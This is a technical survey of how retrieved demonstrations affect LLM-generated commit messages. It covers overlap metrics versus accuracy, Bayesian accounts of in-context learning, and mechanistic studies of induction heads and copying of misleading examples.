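The retrieval formulas compare only texts, so they ignore differences in what models already know. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) criticises similarity-based selection for this reason. A retrieved example may resemble the query and still give the model no useful information. Some later methods instead choose demonstrations by their measured effect on the model's output.

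### Higher overlap without greater accuracy

Most of these results are scores for overlap with the developer's wording, which can increase without the message becoming more accurate. Xiong and colleagues measured both overlap and accuracy in the CoRaCMG experiments, using BLEU for all 10,000 commits and correctness ratings out of 5 for 370 of them. The raters did not know which messages came from a model.

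| Source of the message | BLEU without a retrieved commit | BLEU with one | Correctness without | Correctness with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 17.24 | 3.19 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.76 | 12.26 | 3.57 | 3.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.03 | 17.25 | 3.46 | 3.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.87 | 17.42 | 3.65 | 3.81 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 9.94 | 13.31 | 3.02 | 3.03 |

GPT-4o had the largest gain in BLEU, at 89%, and was the only model whose correctness rating fell. The paper's text states that ratings improved for all five models on every criterion, which is inconsistent with its figures. Four of the five changes in correctness are 0.05 or less and could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. DeepSeek-R1's gain of 0.16 is more substantial.

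Average accuracy may have stayed nearly constant because the retrieved commits corrected some messages and made others worse. DeepSeek-R1's low-scoring messages showed misleading semantic transfer and identifier copying, so a model can make these errors even while its average correctness improves.

The developers' messages received 2.78 for correctness, lower than any model's. The raters said these messages were often too short or vague, so they had to go back to the diff to understand the change. BLEU nevertheless uses the developer's message as the reference, so a model can raise its score by imitating a message that readers would consider worse than its own.

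BLEU depends on how many of the generated message's words and short word sequences also occur in the developer's message, so copied words can raise the score. In the invented retry-limit example, suppose the developer wrote "NET-431: Increase retry limit to avoid lost requests". The CoRaCMG scoring software converts text to lower case and splits it at symbols. It would divide the generated message, "NET-412: Increase timeout to avoid dropped connections", into ten tokens, counting the hyphen and the colon. Six of the ten also occur in the developer's message, as do three of the nine pairs of neighbouring tokens.

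The message "Allow two more attempts when a request fails" describes the change accurately but would score zero because it shares no tokens with the developer's message. The message about the timeout would score much higher, even though it describes the wrong change and cites the wrong ticket. Its matching tokens come from the project's ticket format and usual wording, "Increase … to avoid …".

Xiong and colleagues explain their real results in a similar way. Recurring terms such as interface and module names raise BLEU and CIDEr, a metric that gives extra weight to distinctive words. Borrowed sentence patterns raise METEOR and ROUGE-L. They regard this as an improvement in quality, and for a correct message it often is, since teammates benefit from consistent vocabulary, but the same borrowing also raises the score of a false message.

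NNGen, an older system, is an extreme case. It has no language model and reuses the message of the most similar old commit without checking whether it fits the new change, though some of the reused messages may well have fitted. In tests by Wu and colleagues on a large standard dataset, NNGen had an average BLEU of 17.98, while GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 retrieved demonstrations scored 18.04. On newer commits from the same projects, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a clear lead, with 32.99 against 26.90.

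Retrieving related code from the project increases overlap much less than retrieving old commit messages. *Contextual Code Retrieval for Commit Message Generation* (2025) reports that its code-retrieval system, C3Gen, raised GPT-4o's BLEU only from 9.12 to 9.34, although people judged C3Gen's messages more complete and informative. This supports the view that old messages raise BLEU mainly by supplying wording.

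Wu and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.25 between BLEU and human ratings, compared with 0.46 for ratings by GPT-4. Their raters judged how informative, concise and readable each message was but did not score correctness separately, so a fluent message with a plausible but false reason could do well on all three. The CAMGen paper by Xiong and colleagues describes a study by Tsvetkov and others in which BLEU was only weakly related to how much editing a message needed before developers could use it.

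The strongest evidence that retrieval can improve accuracy comes from ERICommiter. Xue and colleagues report that human reviewers rated its messages more accurate than messages written with the fixed demonstration, for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The CoRaCMG ratings changed less, but the two studies used different baselines. CoRaCMG's baseline had no demonstration, while ERICommiter's had one that was probably irrelevant to most queries and may have made the messages worse. The researchers had also removed many uninformative messages from the pool that ERICommiter retrieved from.

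Xue and colleagues also had an 11-member team use ERICommiter for two months, and the team accepted 98.1% of the 364 messages it generated. This suggests that obvious errors were rare, but it does not show that the messages were accurate. Team members had to fill out a form to reject a message but could accept one without explanation. They complained mainly that some messages were too general or covered only part of a diff. Those faults are easier to notice than a believable reason taken from another commit.

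### Tests outside commit messages

Gao and colleagues estimated how much retrieval loses when it compares only inputs. They tested code summarisation, in which a model describes what a piece of code does. They chose demonstrations whose descriptions resembled the correct answer to the query, which is impossible in normal use because the answer isn't yet known. This gave a BLEU score of 27.69, compared with 22.35 when BM25 chose demonstrations by comparing code. The demonstrations with the most similar inputs are therefore often not the best ones for the output. However, part of the gap is an artefact, because a demonstration chosen for its resemblance to the correct answer also supplies words that raise the BLEU score.

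Detecting security flaws avoids this problem because each answer is yes or no. In *On Selecting Few-Shot Examples for LLM-based Code Vulnerability Detection*, Hannan, Jia and colleagues (2025) asked three models whether pieces of code contained a vulnerability. They compared 20 random demonstrations with the 20 nearest neighbours (the programs whose embeddings had the highest cosine similarity to the query's). The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable programs that the model flags.

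| Test set | Gemma 3 4B: random → nearest | GPT-5-mini: random → nearest | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B: random → nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseVul | 0.480 → 0.524 | 0.455 → 0.525 | 0.411 → 0.690 |
| NodeMedic | 0.804 → 0.854 | 0.860 → 0.855 | 0.739 → 0.814 |
| PrimeVul | 0.422 → 0.571 | 0.577 → 0.582 | 0.304 → 0.104 |
| SVEN, C and C++ | 0.564 → 0.258 | 0.647 → 0.614 | 0.345 → 0.075 |
| SVEN, Python | 0.584 → 0.625 | 0.784 → 0.889 | 0.514 → 0.775 |

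The nearest neighbours did better than random demonstrations in 10 of the 15 comparisons, but worse for all three models on the C and C++ programs. With the nearest neighbours, Qwen flagged only 6% of the vulnerable programs in PrimeVul and 4% in the C and C++ set, so it was answering "no" almost every time. Its accuracy on these two balanced sets was close to 50%, which is what guessing would score, with random demonstrations as well. Its lowest scores therefore reflect a change in its usual answer more than a loss of ability to find flaws.

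Hannan and colleagues conclude that the nearest neighbours were unhelpful on these sets but do not establish why. One possible reason is that PrimeVul and SVEN contain pairs of programs, one vulnerable and one safe. The programs in a pair can look almost identical but need opposite answers, so similarity is a poor guide to the label. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the nearest neighbours helped every model on SVEN's Python programs, which also come in pairs.

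Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested more directly when similarity helps. For each query, they compared using the most similar questions from a pool as demonstrations, using the least similar, and using a set chosen without retrieval, and they averaged the results over five models. The most similar questions worked better than the least similar on BANKING77, a task of sorting bank customers' questions into categories. They did worse than both alternatives on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, where the demonstrations included the reasoning behind each answer.

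Chung and colleagues explain that bank questions with similar wording usually belong in the same category, whereas similar-looking mathematics problems may need different methods. A worked solution to a similar-looking problem can therefore lead the model to follow the wrong steps. Commit messages resemble both kinds of task. Two edits to the same module usually need the same ticket format and vocabulary, so a similar commit is a good guide to style. But the edits may have entirely different purposes, as the timeout and retry changes do, so the similar commit is a much less reliable guide to what the message should say.

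## How a mismatched example can strengthen the prior

The timeout commit in the retry-limit example doesn't mention exponential backoff, but it may still make the model more likely to use that term. The commit's message includes a reason for the change, so a model that follows the same pattern will include one too. The query diff contains no reason, so the model has to draw one from its prior. The prior stays the same, but it now determines a part of the message that the model might otherwise have left out.

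### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed a theory that makes this idea more precise in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). Most documents keep to one kind of content. For example, a short biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model in training has to infer what kind of document it is reading, and it can use the same ability on demonstrations in a prompt. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", it infers that each line pairs a name with a nationality and continues with "Polish".

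As before, write D for the demonstrations and q for the query. Let y be the output and z a possible pattern, such as "describe the edit and give a reason". A simplified version of the formula is

p(y | D, q) = Σ_z p(y | q, z) · p(z | D, q)

The sum runs over the patterns the model has learned. The factor p(z | D, q) is the weight of a pattern given the prompt, and p(y | q, z) is the probability of the output under that pattern. By Bayes' theorem, the weight is proportional to p(D, q | z) · p(z), so a pattern gains weight if it makes the demonstrations likely. In the original formula, the probability of the output under a pattern also depends on the demonstrations. Leaving them out of that factor ignores direct copying, for which models have separate circuits, and isolates the demonstrations' influence through the pattern.

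Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of examples grows without limit, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one. The proof requires each example to carry enough information to distinguish the true pattern from all others, despite jumps between examples that are rare in ordinary text, such as from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". It also assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of simple random processes called hidden Markov models, that the model has learned this mixture perfectly, and that the true pattern is part of it.

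The researchers then trained small models on an artificial language with five patterns. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when all the training text followed one pattern, and when the prompts used patterns that were absent from training. In some settings, though, the models did worse with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unusual structure lowered accuracy at first.

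We can conclude little about CoRaCMG from a guarantee about unlimited examples, because CoRaCMG normally supplies only one. The timeout commit fits many patterns equally well. Its message could show that commit messages begin with a ticket number, give reasons, or concern connections, and one example isn't enough to determine which of these patterns should apply to the new message.

### Evidence for and against the Bayesian account

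The theory has predicted some behaviour of real models well. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied how a model switches from its usual behaviour to one that the examples show. Without steering, their formula for the odds of the new behaviour is

log odds = b + γ · N^(1−α)

Here b is the log odds before any examples, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes each further example count for less. In the experiments, Llama 3.1 8B received up to 128 examples of answers from personas it would normally reject, such as a narcissist. The full formula, which also covers steering, predicted held-out results with an average correlation of 0.98. However, its four parameters were fitted to averages over many prompts, and the main tests involved only yes-or-no answers.

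Capability also seems to matter. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families, all without instruction training. The larger and more capable models changed their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem when given new evidence.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) argue in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that it is not. Their test relies on a model's own guesses not being new evidence. If a Bayesian model reads 50 coin flips and then generates more, its estimate of the coin's bias should not drift on average. Most of the models tested passed when generating 25 flips, although GPT-4 often failed, and violations became more frequent at 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test. These are simple synthetic tasks, and small errors can build up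 over a long run of generated data, but the results rule out exact Bayesian inference in those models.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models fictional protein classes with all the relevant probabilities, then asked for updated probabilities after each experiment. Without reasoning, all five models gave the correct class a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian procedure did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer. This shows that models can carry out Bayesian calculations in writing, which is different from the implicit inference that Xie and colleagues describe.

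*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) adds that the original proof does not apply to arbitrary natural-language prompts. For commit messages, the formula is therefore best treated as an approximation. The explanation of "exponential backoff" needs only the weaker claim that a demonstration affects what kinds of content the model includes, while training helps determine the details.

### The retry-limit example in numbers

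Consider two patterns for the message: describing the edit alone, and describing it with a reason. Suppose the model gives a reason with probability 0.1 when it has no demonstration, and 0.8 when the prompt contains the timeout commit. Suppose also that, once it gives a reason, it mentions exponential backoff with probability 0.3, as in "Increase retry limit to support exponential backoff". If the term never appears without a reason, its total probability is

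- without the demonstration: 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03
- with the demonstration: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

With these invented figures, the demonstration makes the term eight times as likely, even though it doesn't contain the term or change the relative probabilities of the possible reasons.

At temperature 0, the change in probability can determine whether the model gives a reason at all. The model ends the message after describing the edit when a reason has probability 0.1, but continues when that probability is 0.8, and it will mention exponential backoff if that is the most probable continuation.

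The demonstration can also make an opening such as "Increase retry limit and add" more likely. The fourth check in the test of origin would miss this effect, because it compares a term's probability after the same opening. Detecting it would require comparing how often the term appears in complete messages. This would take many samples, because if 3% of zero-shot messages included the term, a set of ten would still have about a three in four chance of not including it.

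The mismatch that matters is between what the old message contains and what the new diff shows. Even a commit that made the same kind of edit could cause the problem if its message gave a reason. The download commit's message, "Increase retry limit for downloads", gives no reason, so that commit probably would not cause it.

This suggests a possible drawback of ERICommiter's filter, which keeps old messages that explain why a change was made. Those messages are more informative, but they may lead the model to give reasons that the new diff does not contain. Any such harm was too small to cancel the gain in accuracy that reviewers reported.

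### Related evidence from other tasks

This account is based on reasoning and still needs a direct test on commit messages. *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (2024) describes a hypothetical case with the same structure. The prompt contains definite integrals with their values, and more examples make the form of the answer clearer. A model that cannot integrate may then produce a number in the right form but with the wrong value. The false answers that Simhi and colleagues collected, such as "John F. Kennedy", may have a similar explanation.

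The closest experimental evidence concerns forms. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models a social media post with a count of likes and replies but no reply text, then asked how people had reacted. The input did not contain the answer. Usman varied only the required answer format.

| Model | Invented a reaction in free text | In a form with an "insufficient evidence" option | In a form with required fields |
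|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost never invented a reaction in free text, but always did when the form required one. The open-weight models often invented one even in free text, so the form had less room to raise their rate. Haiku scored 0% with required fields because it refused to fill in the form, and Opus usually refused too.

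A required field demands content much more strongly than a demonstration does, and a commit message is free text, so the model can leave out the reason. In a second test, Usman asked for details of a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 cases because it had to choose from a fixed list, but it never invented a quotation because it could write that none was available. The experiment supports the idea that asking for missing content can lead a model to invent it, but suggests that the effect may be weaker when the model can omit or qualify its answer.

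In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) tested the effect of demonstrations on 13 models. They used 614 questions about radiology reports, 154 of which the reports did not answer. They first gave the models two demonstrations with answers, then added a third in which the correct output was that the report did not contain the information.

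After this example was added, 12 of the 13 models declined more of the answerable questions, while the quality of the answers they still gave stayed about the same. This matches the distinction between giving a reason and choosing one. The added example was also the last of the three, so its position or the larger number of examples may have contributed to the increase in refusals.

The models gave 55 fewer false answers in total, with most of the reduction coming from one model, but they also withdrew 272 answers to answerable questions. About three-quarters of those withdrawn answers had been at least half right by F1, a measure of word overlap. If the same happens with commit messages, a demonstration without a reason might suppress good reasons along with invented ones.

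### An experiment with commit messages

A direct test could use commits whose diffs contain no reason for the change. For each one, the same model would write messages under four conditions:

1. With no demonstration.
2. With a similar commit whose message gives a reason, such as "NET-412: Increase timeout to avoid dropped connections".
3. With the same commit after the researchers delete the reason, leaving "NET-412: Increase timeout".
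4. With the same commit after they replace the reason with an equally long phrase that gives none, such as "NET-412: Increase timeout from 10 to 30 seconds".

Annotators who did not know the condition would record whether each message gave a reason, whether the diff supported that reason, and whether its terms appeared in the demonstration. If the account is right, unsupported terms from outside the demonstration should be more common in the second condition than in the third or fourth. The fourth condition tests whether a longer old message is enough to cause the increase.

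The researchers should also compare the terms within messages that give reasons. If "exponential backoff" appears in about the same share of those messages in every condition, the demonstration mainly affects whether the model gives a reason. If its share rises in the second condition, the subject of the old commit may be making related terms more likely. If the only extra reasons came from the old message, that would be evidence against this account and for semantic transfer.

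A second set of commits should have diffs that state the reason for the change, for example in a code comment. For these commits, a demonstration that includes a reason should lead the model to give more reasons that the diff supports. Without this comparison, a method that removed all reasons would look like an improvement.

### When the prior overrides the input

The prior can also cause errors when the input contains everything the model needs. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argued that models have trouble producing improbable text even when the task has one definite answer. In a simple letter-shifting cipher, for example, models do better when the hidden message is common text than when it is rare, although the procedure is the same.

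Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, investigated the problem by asking the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to decode ciphers, form acronyms and count repeated letters. In one case it correctly decoded a word letter by letter as i, n, f, i, d, e, l, then answered "infield", which begins with a more probable token than "infidel". In the counting task, it did well when the answer was a multiple of ten and scored 0% on most other numbers.

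To find which layers the prior influenced, the researchers first estimated the prior by asking the model to guess an answer before it saw the input. They then used a technique called the logit lens to convert the internal state at each of the 32 layers into scores for possible answers, and compared each layer's ranking with the prior's. Most layers correlated with the prior on either nearly all questions or almost none. This suggests the prior's influence is concentrated in some layers, although correlation alone does not show that those layers cause the errors.

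Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by adding the instruction "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt and, in separate tests, by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 to 8,000 examples. None of the answers in the test set appeared in the fine-tuning data.

| Version of Llama 3 | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| With the added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
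| Fine-tuned across the model | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuned in the best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The instruction is the clearest evidence that the original model could often have found the right answer, because it added no information about the task. But it barely helped with the cipher. An instruction can also fail when it conflicts with the output format. When Usman told GPT-5.5 not to infer people's reactions, the model still invented them in every case where the form required an answer.

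The larger gains from fine-tuning are harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the tasks better as well as learned to rely less on its prior. Zhang and colleagues found smaller gains on multiplication and on writing out a given number of letters, where the prior should matter less. This supports their interpretation that fine-tuning reduces reliance on the prior, but those tasks also differ in other ways. Two attempts to steer the model's internal activations did not work reliably. One lowered accuracy on both tasks with reported results, and the other raised accuracy on counting to 19.8% but lowered it on acronyms to 6.7%.

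These corrections would not recover the reason for the retry change, because the diff doesn't contain one. A model less influenced by its prior could at best leave the reason out.

Liu, Yu and He (2024) studied a more open-ended task in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*. They asked models to propose a rule that distinguishes two groups, such as genuine and fake hotel reviews, then measured how accurately the rule sorted new cases. In the basic version of the test, GPT-4o received either 30 labelled demonstrations or none. Its best rules averaged 68.6% accuracy across five datasets in both conditions.

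Changing the demonstrations also made little difference. The researchers swapped the labels of the two groups, assigned labels at random, or showed examples from only one group. Most of these changes moved accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. The main exception was the hotel reviews, where swapping the labels reduced accuracy by about 4.5 points. In a related test, swapping them changed nearly half of the predictions.

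GPT-4o also applied the rules to the new cases, so it could have used its own knowledge to make up for a poor rule. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with a prompt that did not mention the task, and again found little difference on average between rules written with and without demonstrations. The study is good evidence that the prior can supply most of the content even when the prompt includes relevant examples. It cannot show whether demonstrations make the model more inclined to produce that content, because every prompt asked for a rule.

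### When demonstrations weaken the prior

There is an obvious objection to this account: demonstrations usually weaken the prior by adding evidence, a shift that controlled experiments can measure. In the persona tests, Llama began with a strong tendency to reject the new behaviour but followed it almost every time after enough examples. The formula from Bigelow and colleagues gives the number of examples at which the two behaviours become equally likely:

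N* = (−b / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b is −4 (odds of about 55 to 1 against the new behaviour), γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The crossover then comes at 16 examples. After one example, the probability of the new behaviour is only about 5%.

Both effects are possible because a demonstration can influence two probabilities. If w is the unsupported term and r means that the message gives a reason, and if w appears only in reasons, then

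p(w | D, q) = p(r | D, q) · p(w | r, D, q)

A demonstration can make a model more likely to give a reason, but make that reason less likely to use this particular term. The term becomes more likely overall only if the first effect outweighs the second. The figures below are also invented.

| Prompt | Chance of a reason | Chance of "exponential backoff" given a reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
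| Timeout commit | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.240 |
| Timeout commit, whose reason the model often copies | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| Timeout commit, with the real reason stated in the query diff | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Download commit, whose message gives no reason | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |

Including the timeout commit in the prompt would make the term less likely overall only if the chance of the term when the model gives a reason fell below 0.0375. Calibration against common tokens might help lower that chance, but it would not necessarily stop the model from giving a reason.

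The prior should therefore have more influence when the demonstration includes a kind of content that the model would normally omit and the query doesn't supply. The effect should be small if the model nearly always gives reasons anyway. It also depends on how strongly one example affects the pattern. Raising the chance of a reason from 0.1 to 0.8 is a change of 3.6 in log odds, which is large for a single commit. A change of 1 would raise that chance to only 0.23 and the chance of "exponential backoff" to 0.07.

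The prior should lose influence when the query contains the required information, or when many consistent examples show how to derive the answer from the input. The persona examples were consistent because every answer pointed to the same behaviour. A project's commits usually have different reasons, so several examples could teach the model that commit messages include reasons without helping it find the reason for the new change. More demonstrations might therefore increase the number of invented reasons.

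## What happens inside the model

The Bayesian account describes how demonstrations change the probabilities of outputs, but not which parts of the model are responsible. Researchers look for those parts by recording a model's internal activations, altering some of them and measuring how the output changes. Their experiments cover labels, facts and arithmetic rules, but not unsupported terms in commit messages, so they can only suggest how those terms might arise.

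Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and updates it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, adds a result computed from the token's own vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns these scores into probabilities. Only attention moves information from one token to another, so a ticket number in a demonstration has to pass through attention heads to reach the output. Researchers associate MLPs more with facts learned in training, so MLPs are a likely source of prior-driven terms.

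### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a simple copying mechanism that uses two attention heads in different layers:

1. The head in the earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector.
2. The induction head, in the later layer, starts from the current token, A. It attends to an earlier token, B, that came straight after another A.
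3. The induction head raises the logit of B, which makes the model more likely to write B next.

If token A was followed by token B earlier in the prompt, the model predicts B when A appears again. This rule works for any A and B, even in random sequences, so the model can reproduce a ticket number that never appeared in the training text.

Suppose the prompt in the retry-limit example puts the label "Message:" before the old message and again at the end, where the new message should begin. Suppose also that the model splits NET-412 into "NET", "-" and "412". The last token of the prompt is a colon, and "NET" followed the same label earlier, so an induction head raises the logit of "NET". If the model writes "NET", the head then raises the logit of "-", and after that "412".

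Induction could produce "timeout" in the same way. The correct message and the old one both contain the word "Increase", and in the old message the next word is "timeout". But induction can also help produce the correct message, because an induction head copies what followed a matching token whether the match is in the demonstration or the query. Once the model has written "retry", the head can match that token in the query diff and copy the rest of `retry_limit`.

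Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers and removed individual heads more than 50,000 times. In small models made only of attention layers, they found strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational. Induction heads form at the same point in training as in-context learning suddenly improves. They also proposed that large models use a looser version of the rule, in which A only has to resemble the earlier token. This version could carry over an old commit's purpose as well as its exact words.

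Later experiments support a causal role for induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without them but stayed above chance, and removing random heads had little effect. Other parts of the model matter too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a study of eight small models, found that removing the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head did damage at least comparable to removing the head itself.

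The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning has held up less well. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that few-shot performance depends more on function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the demonstrations show. The findings differ partly because Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, not how well it performs few-shot tasks. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tested both measures in three models. Removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads did more harm to the prediction of later tokens.

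This suggests that induction heads are good candidates for copying identifiers into commit messages. Function-vector heads might instead carry a pattern such as "describe the edit and give a reason", which could lead the model to add a term based on its prior. No study has tested either idea directly on commits.

### The copying effect

Retrieval gives these copying mechanisms more to match, because it selects demonstrations that share text with the query. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, found that similarity also makes a demonstration's label matter more. They asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to label reviews as positive or negative. Random labels worked about as well as correct ones when the demonstrations were randomly chosen reviews, but much worse when the demonstrations were the reviews most similar to the query.

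In one query, a reviewer wrote that a media player was "not worth the price". The closest demonstration read "This player is not worth any price." The model gave the query the same label as this demonstration, whether that label was "great" or "terrible". Lyu and colleagues call this the copying effect.

They then put the query itself among the demonstrations. When this copy had the wrong label, GPT-J gave that label in 73.9% of cases, and GPT-NeoX, a larger model, did so in 81.7%. Without demonstrations, GPT-J mislabelled only 26.8% of the reviews in this dataset.

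This experiment used "channel" scoring, which chooses the label that makes the text of the review most probable. The prompt already contained the whole review next to the wrong label, so the model could raise that label's score by repeating the review. The figures may therefore reflect copying the review more than copying the label, and a model that had to write the label itself might behave differently.

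The copying effect is still relevant to both demonstration errors, since the timeout commit also pairs a similar input with an output that is wrong for the query. But the experiment tested labels, each a single choice from a short list, so it can't show whether a model would copy a name, a purpose or both.

### False demonstrations and overthinking

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked inside models for the cause of a similar error. They gave each model up to 40 demonstrations from one of 14 text-classification tasks. The labels were either all correct or consistently swapped, for example with every positive review labelled "negative". After 40 demonstrations, GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate with swapped labels than with correct ones.

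Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the answers decoded from GPT-J's internal state at each of its 28 layers. Up to about the 13th layer, accuracy was similar with correct and swapped labels. After that, it rose with correct labels and fell with swapped ones, a decline they call overthinking. To find out which components caused the decline, they removed some from the later layers and measured accuracy with swapped labels again.

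| Model | Full model | Without late attention heads | Without late MLPs | Without late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads helped as much as removing the late layers entirely, which suggests that attention is the main cause. The evidence for this comes mainly from GPT-J, because the standard errors are about 1.5 points and the changes in GPT-NeoX could be noise.

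The researchers then looked for "false induction heads", which attend to the false labels of earlier examples from the query's own category. Given "beet", for example, one such head attended to the false label "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". The researchers chose the five GPT-J heads with the strongest pattern on a toy task and set their outputs to zero. Across the 14 real tasks, this reduced the gap between correct and swapped labels by 38.9% on average, while removing five random heads barely reduced it.

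These heads match inputs by category, so they are more relevant to misleading semantic transfer than to identifier copying. However, the reduction was only about 15% when half of the labels were correct. A retrieved commit differs even more from the main experiment, because its message accurately describes its own diff and it may be the only demonstration.

Newer work confirms part of this account and revises the rest. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) also finds the correct answer in the middle layers of Pythia and Llama models before the upper layers override it. But the models favoured the demonstrated labels even when these were varied nonsense words, so there was no single false label for a head to copy. The paper proposes that models treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of possible answers. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identifies two further groups of heads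 that help process false demonstrations. It also warns that removing false induction heads may damage useful abilities, since such heads help models solve a cipher and add in base 8.

### Copying words and copying ideas

Identifier copying and misleading semantic transfer may involve different attention heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) ranks heads separately by how strongly they copy individual tokens and concepts, where a concept is a unit such as a name that spans several tokens. The top heads in the two rankings hardly overlap, and the scores are uncorrelated. Concept-copying heads are mostly in the early-to-middle layers, while token-copying heads are more scattered and more common in late layers. These measurements concern copying in general, so they don't show that the heads cause errors.

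*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) offers a possible reason why an example that resembles the query has so much influence. It describes a process in which each demonstration's label takes in information about its text, and induction heads then copy information from the labels whose internal representations resemble the query's. If the process is similar for commit messages, retrieval may select the demonstrations that these heads copy from most strongly.

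A model can also adopt an idea without induction heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B adopts an answer suggested in the prompt. None of the ten heads most involved met the criteria for an induction head. The same heads carried the suggestion even when it described the answer without using any of its words. This matters for semantic transfer, in which the wrong purpose may appear in new wording.

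Disabling a few attention heads had the largest effect in models that describe images. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three such models with prompts that overstated the number of objects in an image, for example by asking for a description of four waterlilies when there were three. The models repeated the false number in 43% to 64% of their answers. Disabling three heads in one model and ten in each of the others reduced this to between 1% and 10%, while disabling random heads left it at 38% to 58%.

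A false number that contradicts the input resembles a copied ticket number, although the false number came from an instruction rather than a demonstration. The most influential heads were in the first layer of each model, while the false induction heads in GPT-J were in late layers. Where copying happens therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

### The neuron experiment in Qwen3-4B

In *When Context Misleads* (September 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues looked for individual MLP neurons that make the base version of Qwen3-4B follow misleading demonstrations. Their prompts, taken from the FakeContext-Bench benchmark, contain a false rule, examples of it and then a question about the real world. One false rule is that force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, which gives 24 newtons for the question. The correct calculation uses the change in velocity and gives 8 newtons.

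The researchers started with 700 families of false rules and took one question from each. They compared the complete prompt with a version that kept the rule statement and the question but left out the demonstrations. They recorded each neuron's activation just before the first token at which the true and false answers differ. Five families had no usable token of this kind. Of the remaining 695, the researchers used 486 to select neurons and kept 209 for the test.

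For each neuron, let Δa be the change in its activation when the demonstrations are present. The selection used three quantities:

- S, the mean of Δa divided by its standard deviation, had to be positive.
- C, the share of families in which Δa had its more common sign, had to be at least 0.60.
- O, the neuron's average direct contribution to the true answer's score minus the false answer's, had to be negative.

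The researchers ranked the qualifying neurons by |O| · S · C. They considered only layers 24 to 35, the last third of the model, where a neuron's direct effect on the output is easier to interpret. Even the top-ranked neuron responded weakly and inconsistently to the demonstrations, with S = 0.14 and C = 0.605.

For the test, they gave the model the complete prompts for the 209 held-out families but replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from the prompts without demonstrations. They then measured the change in the margin, the logit of the true answer's token minus the logit of the false answer's token. A positive change favours the true answer.

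| Neurons replaced | Change in margin | Standard error | Change ÷ standard error | Range for five random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | +0.024 | 0.035 | 0.7 | −0.005 to 0.006 |
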